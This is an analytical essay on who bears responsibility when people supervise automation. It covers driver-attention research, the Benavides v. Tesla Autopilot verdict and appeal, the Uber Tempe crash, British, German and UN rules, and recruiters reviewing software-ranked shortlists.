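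Drivers tended to be more prepared to intervene with the system they trusted less. Many said they were fully alert with Full Self-Driving Beta but more relaxed with Autopilot, and one described looking at the scenery and enjoying the ride. Others said that automation made them more attentive because they could look further ahead and check their mirrors. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned keeping one. A few admitted applying weight to the wheel so that the car would register hands on it when there were none.

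Nineteen drivers explicitly accepted responsibility for the car. One said, "I'm completely responsible for it. I'm gonna lose in court." They understood the job they had taken on, but some of them described being less able to do it when the car drove well, so knowing that one is responsible is not enough to keep a driver alert. The counts cover only drivers who raised a subject, and the researchers recruited largely through groups for Tesla enthusiasts, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each habit is among all drivers.

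Crash reports point in a similar direction but are harder to interpret. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,669 crashes in which drivers were using Level 1 or Level 2 features with 324,869 other crashes, all reported in Chinese media between 2015 and 2025. Where reports gave the relevant details, distraction contributed to 28.7% of the crashes with automation and 9.8% of the others, and fatigue to 18.5% and 12.1%. Brake-related problems were also more common with automation (48.0% against 26.1%), but the researchers suggest that some of these were late handovers or late reactions by the driver rather than broken brakes.

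Journalists prefer severe and unusual crashes, such as one in which the driver was on the phone while the car drove itself. That preference alone could raise the share of distracted drivers in news reports. Many reports lacked key details, and the people involved may have blamed the road or the vehicle to avoid liability. Zhao and colleagues also had no figures for how far people drove with the features on, and could not tell whether the automation caused any given crash. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that automation makes drivers inattentive, though it is better evidence of what the public reads about such crashes. It cannot show whether automated cars crash more often.

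### Steering together or taking turns

One way to keep drivers involved is to have them steer along with the automation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator at Delft to compare this shared mode with a traded mode, in which the driver and the automation took turns. In the shared mode, they could turn the steering wheel at the same time, and each could sense the other's force. In the traded mode, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than a slight force, and gradually resumed after the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

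Twenty-four people each drove one manual trial and eight automated ones, four in each of two modes. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a country road and overtook slower vehicles while others approached in the opposite lane. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected them, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

Participants reacted sooner in the shared mode, used less peak force, and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction time is less certain because the researchers had to define a reaction differently in each mode. In the shared mode, a reaction began when the driver and the automation steered against each other, and in the traded mode, it began when the driver gained full authority. The researchers calculated time to collision the same way in both modes, so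 the difference in that measure is better evidence that shared steering helped.

The researchers also measured steering conflict, which is how strongly the driver and the automation pulled in opposite directions. They expected less conflict in the shared mode but found no difference. In both modes, participants who experienced more conflict were less likely to feel that the car had understood their intentions. This was the only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and feelings that the researchers confirmed. Its p-value was 0.001, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even among 15 tests.

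The car was following a prerecorded path, so it did not understand anybody. Participants reported more control in trials where they reacted later, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A driver's feeling of control is therefore a poor measure of ability. Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes and did not differ significantly.

These results are weak evidence about an ordinary driver an hour into a journey. The participants were students and researchers from Delft, aged 23 to 36. They had no pedals, and each trial lasted under two minutes. The experimenters had told them that the automation might miss objects, and it did so every time, so they had good reason to stay alert. George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary evidence for their method and note that better versions of either mode might perform differently.

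### Designs that raise ability

Some cars on the market already allow a form of shared steering, which Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) call cooperative steering in *Design intent gets lost in translation*. The system that centres the car in its lane stays on while the driver steers within the lane. At the time of their study, Ford and Nissan had designed their systems this way, but Tesla and General Motors had not. The Delft experiment gives some support to such designs in a silent failure, because a driver who is already steering has less to do before correcting the car.

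Better displays can help drivers notice and understand failures. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Liu and He (2026) tested displays that projected information onto the driver's view of the road, using silent failures in a simulator with 48 people. Their analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. But a display can show only what the car has detected or is about to do, so it helps with an undetected pedestrian only if the driver notices that the pedestrian is missing from the display.

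Driver monitoring is meant to keep drivers attentive, but its results are mixed. Sensors that check for force on the steering wheel are easy to fool, as the Tesla interviews showed. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Gershon, Haus and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 drivers who were new to partial automation as they used a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's attention reminders limited how long the drivers could ignore it, but the drivers learned the sequence of reminders and used the gaps for other activities. Cameras that track where a driver is looking measure attention more directly, and Liang and colleagues describe visual attention as a strong predictor of delayed responses. A car with such a camera could warn a distracted driver earlier, although the camera can fail in poor light or when its view is obstructed.

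An automatic safe stop is meant for drivers who do not respond at all. The HAVEit test cars showed that engineers can build one, and the Tesla in Gershon and colleagues' study also slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot if reminders failed. Neither example shows how many crashes the feature prevents. A safe stop also cannot help in most silent failures, because a car that has not detected the danger will not trigger the stop.

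Wang and Zhou found that, in their data, danger often increases in the seconds just after a takeover, while the driver's braking builds up. They therefore recommend that the car keep checking whether the driver is braking hard enough. Existing brake-assist systems can add force when a driver brakes too weakly to avoid a collision. The car and driver would then both contribute during the takeover, instead of the car's job ending the moment the driver takes over.

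### Blame for a crash the driver could hardly avoid

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame drivers less when the drivers had little chance of avoiding a crash. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online, and each read one of five stories about Robyn, whose car had been driving itself successfully for a long time. In each story, the car encountered an unfamiliar situation and prompted Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

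| What Robyn was doing | Kind of distraction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Paying full attention to the car and the road | None | None |
| Looking for a new podcast | Intentional | Seconds |
| Thinking about dinner | Unintentional | Seconds |
| Reading news articles | Intentional | Minutes |
| Daydreaming about holiday plans | Unintentional | Minutes |

The published table describes Robyn as inattentive for "a few seconds" in the holiday story. This is probably an error, because elsewhere the researchers describe both long distractions as lasting minutes. If participants did read "seconds", the comparison between long and short distractions is unreliable, but this hardly affects the comparison between the driver and the manufacturer.

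Participants rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take control, then the responsibility of Robyn, the car and the manufacturer, all on scales from 0 to 100. The analysis excluded 12 people who failed attention checks. In the statistical model, the baseline for the driver's responsibility was 78.4. The car's responsibility was 65.4 points lower and the manufacturer's was 55.6 points lower.

Participants recognised that distraction made it harder to avoid the crash. In the researchers' equations, Robyn's perceived ability was about 75 when attentive and averaged 41 when distracted. Yet participants blamed the distracted Robyn more, and shifted none of the blame to the car or the manufacturer. Neither the length of the distraction nor whether Robyn had chosen it made a significant difference. The last result is striking because prior fault applies far more clearly to a driver who reads the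 news than to one whose mind wanders.

Perceived ability had no significant effect of its own. For each extra point of ability, blame rose by 0.07 points (99% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.23). The result is consistent with a small effect of ability but not with blame rising point for point with ability, which would have given a figure of 1. Beckers and colleagues also compare the two ratings directly and conclude that many participants assigned more responsibility than the driver's ability could justify. That comparison is looser because the ratings measure different things, so 40 points of ability can't be equated with 40 points of responsibility.

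The wording of the questions may have strengthened the result. Participants rated whether Robyn "can" take control, and some may have taken this to mean only that the car had a steering wheel and a brake. They also rated responsibility in general, a term deliberately left open to its legal, causal, moral and role senses. A rating of 78 may therefore partly reflect whose job it was to take over, which is different from how much resentment Robyn deserved. Because the car sounded a request to take over, the study does not show how people judge a driver when the automation fails without warning.

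### When the human and the machine both err

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) used stories in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver stays on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver is on course to hit the pedestrian and the backup fails to step in, so both make a mistake. The researchers asked separately about blame and causal responsibility, and the answers were similar enough to combine.

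When only one driver erred, that driver got most of the blame, and it made no significant difference whether it was human or machine. When both erred, a machine that was the main driver was blamed less if its backup was human. Its average blame rating was 57 out of 100 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup. These ratings combine the car and its maker. In a second study, a machine was rated 60 when it had a human backup and 76 when it drove alone.

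People seem to blame a machine's maker less when there is also a human to blame. The machine did the same thing in each comparison, so its conduct cannot explain the difference. The mere presence of a second culprit cannot explain it either, because blame did not fall when that culprit was another machine. This pattern resembles the pie fallacy, the mistaken belief that one party's guilt leaves less for everyone else.

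The discount did not appear in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Nor did it come from a belief that machines are less capable, since participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent. Beckers and colleagues used different stories and found results in the same direction as the first two studies, but with a much larger gap between the driver and the maker.

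### Misjudging the task or enforcing the role

People may blame drivers heavily because they do not realise how hard it is to supervise automation. Of Beckers and colleagues' participants, 137 had never driven a partially automated car and 64 rarely drove one. Only a few participants mentioned human limits such as slow reactions or wandering attention, and they blamed the driver less. The researchers had not told participants that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods.

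But participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, and they still did not judge the driver less harshly. If they misjudged anything, it was probably how hard it is to stay alert in the time before the crash. Someone who believes that any driver can pay attention for hours by trying will treat daydreaming much like choosing to read the news.

The other explanation is that people hold drivers to a role they accepted. Many participants argued that Robyn had chosen to use the car, should have known from the manual what it required, and had failed to supervise it. This explains why distraction increased blame even though it made the driver less able to act, because a distracted driver has neglected the job. Drivers apply the same standard to themselves. The Tesla users accepted responsibility even though they admitted they were not always ready to intervene,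 and the Delft participants felt responsible in both steering modes.

Roles do not fully explain blame. In Awad and colleagues' stories, a machine acting as backup also had the job of stepping in when the human erred. When it failed, its rating was only 49, lower than when a machine was the main driver. Perhaps people think that only humans can accept a role, and the manufacturer is not blamed because its promise did not appear in the story.

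The driver's role fits more of the evidence than the other explanation does, but it justifies the blame only if an ordinary person can do what the role requires. An ordinary driver can leave a phone alone but may not be able to stay alert for hours, and no one can stop a car when the distance is too short.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by telling half the participants about takeover times and lost vigilance before they read about the crash. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether such information would shift blame. If it did, public education could protect drivers from some unfair judgements. Otherwise, a manufacturer could continue to direct blame at drivers by writing a duty into the manual, even if few drivers could fulfil it.

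## How law divides responsibility for a crash

Participants in an experiment can rate a driver as highly responsible for a crash without deciding who pays, but a court that awards money must decide. Legal systems do so in two main ways. Some let a jury divide the fault into percentages after the crash, while others set in advance who is responsible for the driving at each moment. Either method can protect a driver who had no real chance to act, provided that somebody asks what the driver could have done.

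### Comparative fault

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns a percentage of the fault to each person or company that contributed to a harm, and that percentage determines their share of the damages. Under the older common-law rule, contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly at fault recovered nothing.

The most important case so far arose in Florida, where the comparative-fault statute (Florida Senate, *2025 Florida Statutes*, 2025) makes each liable party pay only for its own percentage of the fault. It replaces joint and several liability, which let a victim collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer. Suppose a crash does $10 million of damage, and a jury puts 90% of the fault on an uninsured driver and 10% on the car's manufacturer. Under joint and several liability, the manufacturer could have to pay the full $10 million and then try to recover $9 million from the driver.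 Under Florida's rule, the manufacturer pays $1 million, and the victim bears whatever the driver cannot pay.

The statute's term "negligence action" includes claims over defective products, as Hawkins Parnell & Young's *How Settlement Credits Work* explains. A defendant may ask the jury to assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit. Another subsection, reproduced in FindLaw's *Florida Statutes Title XLV. Torts § 768.81. Comparative fault* (2025), bars people from recovering anything if they were more than 50% at fault for their own injuries.

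Jurors have no formula for assigning percentages of fault. Under negligence law, they compare each person's conduct with what a reasonably careful person would have done, so they can consider evidence about reaction times and wandering attention. But they do not have to explain their figures, so nobody can check whether they used that evidence. The percentages must also add up to 100, which works better for dividing damages than for judging blame.

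### What happened on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, which limited the car to 45 mph on that road. He pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph while the system kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

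*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists the facts both sides accepted before trial. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching the road, and that nothing prevented him from avoiding the crash. He also knew that he, not the car, was responsible for detecting stop signs.

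These distances make it possible to estimate what he could have done. At 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet every second.

| Point on the approach | Distance from the Tahoe | Time left at 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| McGee could have seen the junction | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Greatest range of the collision warning, according to the owner's manual | 525 feet | 5.8 seconds |
| Autopilot shut itself off | 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |

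An attentive driver had plenty of time, but one who relied on the car's last alert had almost none, because drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to respond to a takeover request. If the car had warned McGee at 525 feet, the longest distance the system was designed to monitor, and he had responded in the average time and braked hard, he would have stopped nearly 100 feet short of the Tahoe. This estimate favours the plaintiffs, because a driver reaching for the floor may need longer than average, and the system would not reliably recognise a vehicle parked off the road at 525 feet.

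McGee had also ignored the system's warnings before. In the three months he owned the car, it recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over after a strikeout, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and was one chime away from another strikeout.

### What Tesla could have prevented

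Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective in three ways, as summarised in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which defends the company. First, Tesla did not use location data to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads ("geofencing"). The owner's manual reserved automated steering for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee activate it on a two-lane country road. Second, the car checked for hands on the wheel instead of using a camera to check where the driver was looking. Third, it did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane.

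The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers strongly enough and had encouraged them to expect too much of Autopilot. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that the system's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. But there was no evidence that he had seen Tesla's best-known promotional video, which claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and he did not think public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had influenced his decision to buy the car.

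In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee was the sole cause. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and the company said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing that pedal. Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the car was made, and Tesla argued that its system met or exceeded industry standards. The Chamber of Commerce adds that designing cars to brake for objects outside the lane would have made them brake for hazards that were not there, which could cause rear-end collisions.

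The two sides disagreed most sharply about causation. Drivers reached for phones long before Autopilot existed, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed in an ordinary car. One of them, the engineer Mary Cummings, believed that he reached down because he trusted the car to compensate for his inattention, but she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" or the system's on-screen messages confused drivers.

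The case against Tesla is stronger if it rests on the strikeouts, because that argument does not require guessing what McGee was thinking. Tesla recorded his misuse of Autopilot for three months and did not significantly restrict his access. The parties agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds, but Tesla could have locked him out of Autopilot in the preceding weeks. Cummings thought that the fix in Tesla's later recall would "probably" have suspended him from Autopilot that day, but a suspension would not have stopped him from dropping his phone while driving.

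### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set total compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for a loss, at $129 million. Of this, $70 million was for Angulo and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a wrongdoer and deter others.

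| Damages | Jury's total | McGee's 67% | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the parents | $59 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $46.90 million | $23.10 million |
| All compensation | $129 million | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | None | $200 million |
| Tesla's bill | | | $242.57 million |

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The judgment therefore did not order him to pay his $86.43 million share, but that share still reduced what Tesla owed. The plaintiffs could recover that part of their loss only from whatever he had agreed to pay them.

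The punitive damages were for Tesla's own conduct, so the jury did not divide them. They make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. As a result, the company owes almost twice the value of the whole harm, although it had only a third of the fault. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla turned down an offer before the trial to settle for $60 million, far less than it now owes.

Jurors gave no reasons for the size of the punitive award. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* mentions evidence about other crashes, exaggerated claims for Autopilot and suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from McGee's car. Tesla called the deletion accusation false and said the judge had found no bad faith. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for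 "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. If Tesla's handling of evidence influenced the award, much of what the company was ordered to pay was unrelated to how much control anyone had over the car.

Whether Tesla owes compensation can depend as much on who was hurt as on who was at fault. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had been injured and had sued Tesla, and the jury had divided fault the same way, Tesla would have owed him nothing for its 33% share because he was more than 50% at fault. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla entirely.

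McGee's 67% share of the fault is easy to justify under the proportionality principle. He had permission to brake and about 11 seconds to do it, he chose to speed, and he had been warned repeatedly about his inattention. He is therefore a poor example of a moral crumple zone. A better test of comparative fault would be a driver with both hands on the wheel whose attention faded after an hour of uneventful automated driving. The rules would allow a jury to treat that driver more leniently, but would not require it to. The jury might not be lenient, given how little Beckers and colleagues' participants distinguished between reading the news and daydreaming.

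### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Electrek (2026) called the verdict the first major victory for plaintiffs against Tesla in an Autopilot wrongful-death case. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

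On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. In its conclusion, which Electrek quotes, the states ask the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they ask it to strike out the punitive damages or limit them to "three times the net compensatory damages". They argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a cap in Florida's statutes.

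The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed its brief on the same day, as did the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

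The word "net" in the states' request determines whether the cap would reduce the punitive award. A cap of three times the full $129 million would be $387 million and would not affect the award. A cap of three times Tesla's 33% share would be $127.71 million, so the driver's fault would indirectly reduce the punitive damages, even though the jury did not divide them. Tesla argues that any other method would punish it for McGee's conduct. It also argues that the Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of net compensation, and that the court should lower the jury's $129 million to $69 million.

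| Possible result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times net compensation | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages capped at net compensation | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| The same cap, with total compensation lowered to $69 million | $22.77 million | $22.77 million | $45.54 million |
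| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | None |

The percentages of fault are the same in the first four rows, although the highest total is more than five times the lowest.

Few such cases reach a jury. Tesla settled at least two more in 2026, one over a pedestrian killed in Arizona by a car using its Full Self-Driving system (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026) and another over an Autopilot death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026).

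### The Tempe crash

In criminal law, prosecutors decide whom to charge and a court decides whether that person is guilty, without assigning percentages of responsibility. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to supervise the car and take over if necessary. She had been streaming a television show on her phone.

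In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported that Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. When the system identified the emergency, it waited one second before responding, a delay that Uber had added to prevent needless hard braking. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a human to do anything useful.

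The board found that even without the alarm, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, and it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their loss of vigilance as contributing factors. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, and although a camera filmed the operators, supervisors seldom checked the recordings.

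Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019, the prosecutor reviewing the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case against Vasquez considered what she could have done. She had the time and the permission to brake, and she was clearly at fault beforehand for choosing to watch a show. But no criminal trial examined the choices of Uber's managers, who had months in which to put a second person back in the car or review the recordings. Elish's observation that blame falls on the nearest human fits this part of the case, even though Vasquez was not blameless.

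### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility by role instead of by percentage. It applies only to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, meaning they can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring them. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when the self-driving feature is on. A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives.

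A user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light. The user keeps other duties, such as having insurance and staying fit to drive. If the car needs a human to take over, it issues a transition demand, the Act's version of a takeover request. The immunity lasts until the transition period ends. The user then has the legal duties of a driver again, even if they have not touched the wheel.

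Suppose a user-in-charge is reading when the car fails to recognise a pedestrian and hits her without issuing any demand. The user has committed no driving offence. Regulators can investigate the company, fine it, or suspend the car's authorisation. The company and its managers can also be prosecuted if they gave regulators false safety information or withheld what they should have disclosed. The user's immunity covers only criminal law. Compensation follows an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself (Singh and Singh, 2025, *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*).

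Britain accounts for drivers' abilities when it authorises a car, before any crash. To be authorised, a car must give users enough time to take control and must be able to deal safely with the situation if they do not. After a crash, the main question is whether that transition period had expired. This makes the result predictable but less sensitive to the individual. If the period were ten seconds, a user who needed eleven to understand a confusing scene would lose the immunity at the same moment as one who was ignoring the alarm. Courts would then have to distinguish between them under ordinary criminal law, based on how far each fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

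The larger limitation is that the immunity does not cover driver assistance. Under the Act, McGee and the driver in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' scenario would both count as ordinary drivers. The Act helps them only indirectly, by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself.

Under the government's timetable, the immunity does not yet protect any user. In June 2025, the Department for Transport announced that pilots of driverless taxi and bus services would begin in spring 2026 and that the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027.

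### Germany and the United Nations

German drivers have had a similar but weaker protection since 2017. The Road Traffic Act lets people using a highly or fully automated system turn their attention away from the traffic. But they must remain ready to notice a request from the car to take over, or obvious circumstances that mean the system is no longer working within its intended conditions, and must then take over without delay.

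The second duty is the main difference from Britain. Suppose heavy snow covers the lane markings, but the car drives on without asking for help. A British user-in-charge could keep reading, but a German driver who did so could be at fault, because anyone would notice heavy snow. If the car misread a single faded marking on a clear day, the German driver should not be at fault, because there would be no obvious sign of a problem.

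German law therefore comes closer to basing responsibility on what the particular driver could have noticed, including when it assigns compensation. The vehicle's keeper is usually liable without fault, while the law presumes that the driver was at fault but lets the driver prove otherwise. Evidence for that defence comes from a recorder, which Singh and Singh note stores when the automation was switched on or off and when it malfunctioned. This flexibility creates uncertainty, because people have to argue after the crash about what was "obvious", and hindsight can distort their judgment.

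In 2021 Germany added rules for vehicles that need no driver within an approved area. A technical supervisor, who may be elsewhere, must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Both sets of rules are in force. Like the British immunity, neither removes a Level 2 driver's duty to supervise the car constantly.

United Nations rules apply earlier and determine which vehicles governments may approve for sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping at Level 3. The car must monitor whether the driver is available to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. In typical takeover experiments, nearly all drivers respond within ten seconds, although not always well.

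The new UN regulation on automated driving systems covers automated driving in general instead of one feature, so it relies less on fixed numbers. Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. They must also show that they manage safety properly throughout the company, and must report on how their vehicles perform on the road. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The treaty governing these regulations gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new one, so this one could not take effect before the end of 2026.

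Neither UN regulation assigns civil or criminal liability for a crash. Both require manufacturers to consider what users can do, but only for users as a group and before the car goes on sale. The approval requirements can still matter after a crash. If a car was required to give ten seconds' notice to take over but gave only two, the driver has good evidence that the failure was not theirs.

### Widen and Koopman's proposal

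All of these statutes are clearest about cars that drive themselves and least helpful when a person and a computer share the driving. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, address shared driving in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023).

Widen and Koopman argue that the law should treat the software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human one. If the software drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, the manufacturer would be liable. This would change what a victim has to prove. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* needed experts to show that Tesla's design was defective, and Tesla could answer that no other car in 2019 did better. Under the proposed rule, the plaintiffs could make the simpler argument that a careful driver who detects a stop sign and a parked car does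 not drive into the car. Industry custom would be no defence, just as a human driver cannot excuse speeding by saying that everyone speeds.

Widen and Koopman then sort driving into four modes. In conventional mode, the human drives, perhaps with help such as cruise control, and is responsible. In autonomous mode, the computer driver is responsible and the human does not have to watch. In testing mode, which covers experimental vehicles like Uber's, the company running the test is responsible. In supervisory mode, which covers the supervised car, the computer steers and the human watches, so either or both can be negligent.

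Two features of the proposal tie a driver's liability to the driver's ability to act. First, responsibility passes to the driver only after a grace period of at least ten seconds from when the car asks for help or switches itself off, so a manufacturer could not escape liability by having its software switch off just before impact. Second, a manufacturer that assigns the driver to supervise the car must monitor the driver effectively and respond when the driver's attention lapses.

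This scheme depends more directly than the others considered here on what a supervising driver could have done. It would protect the attentive driver whose car shut off 1.65 seconds before a collision, and it would give Tesla's record of 23 strikeouts a definite legal effect. It would not excuse McGee, who could have looked up at any time. Critics can object that it gives manufacturers a reason to withhold helpful features, as the Chamber of Commerce says of the *Benavides* verdict. The objection has some force for features that prevent crashes on their own, such as emergency braking, but less for a steering system that gives the driver a reason to stop watching.

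A fixed grace period of ten seconds may also be too short at a complicated junction and longer than necessary on an empty road. It would be hard to apply to McGee's crash, because he was pressing the accelerator while the car steered. Control was shared, and there had been no handover from which to start counting. A court would have to decide how much the speed and the missed stop sign each contributed, and would probably divide the fault into percentages again.

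## What recruiters can do when software ranks applicants

A supervising driver can look up and see a hazard the car has missed, but a recruiter reviewing a shortlist sees only the applicants the software passed. Even a careful reading of those files will not find a good applicant the software rejected. Recruiters' control therefore depends largely on decisions other people made before the list arrived.

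### Who can change the result

The consultancy ISG holds the software provider responsible for the program's design, documentation and monitoring tools, and the employer responsible for the job criteria, the hiring process and the rules about who decides. The table also includes the individual recruiter, whose position varies between companies.

| Point of intervention | Software vendor | Employer | Individual recruiter |
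|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Decides what to build and what evidence to publish | Decides whether to buy it | Usually has no say |
| Setting the criteria | Decides what the program can score | Defines the job and may supply training data | May advise on what the job needs |
| Setting the pass mark | Provides the setting | Chooses the mark | Can move it only if the employer allows |
| Reading files | Decides what the screen displays | Sets the workload and the deadline | Reads the files on the list |
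| Overriding a score | Builds the override or leaves it out | Permits or forbids its use | Can use it on the files they see |
| Auditing the results | Can compare results across customers | Can compare groups of applicants for each job | Sees only their own lists |

Recruiters have the most influence over applicants in the middle of the ranking, and none over those the software has screened out. An employer may give recruiters the final say over who gets the job, but they can choose only from the applicants who remain.

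Other kinds of work have the same arrangement. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes how Facebook moderated posts that users had complained about. An automated system decided which posts a human reviewer would see, based partly on how many people had complained. The reviewers made decisions about the posts they saw but had no influence over those that never reached them.

### A thousand applicants and fifty files

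Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 60 of them would do it well. The software passes 50 applicants, including 30 of the good ones. The recruiter spends three minutes on each of these 50 files, or two and a half hours in total. Even a recruiter who judges every file perfectly can find only 30 of the 60 good applicants, because the software rejected the other 30. Reading the 950 rejected files at the same pace would take 47.5 hours, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work.

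The recruiter in this example has real control over what happens to 5% of the applicants. Company rules may also allow them to open the other applicants' files, but that permission is of little use without time to read the files or some indication of which ones to check. If the program doesn't display rejected files, the recruiter has neither the authority nor the ability to reconsider those applicants.

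A shortlist can also hide bias. Suppose it contains 35 men and 15 women. If 700 men and 300 women applied, the software selected 5% of each group. If 500 of each applied, it selected 7% of the men and 3% of the women. The recruiter sees the same 50 names either way and can't tell these cases apart without knowing how many men and women applied.

### Mistakes that nobody hears about

Recruiters learn about some of their mistakes, because the manager of an unsuitable hire will probably complain within months. But when they reject someone who would have excelled, that person goes to work elsewhere and the employer never finds out about the mistake.

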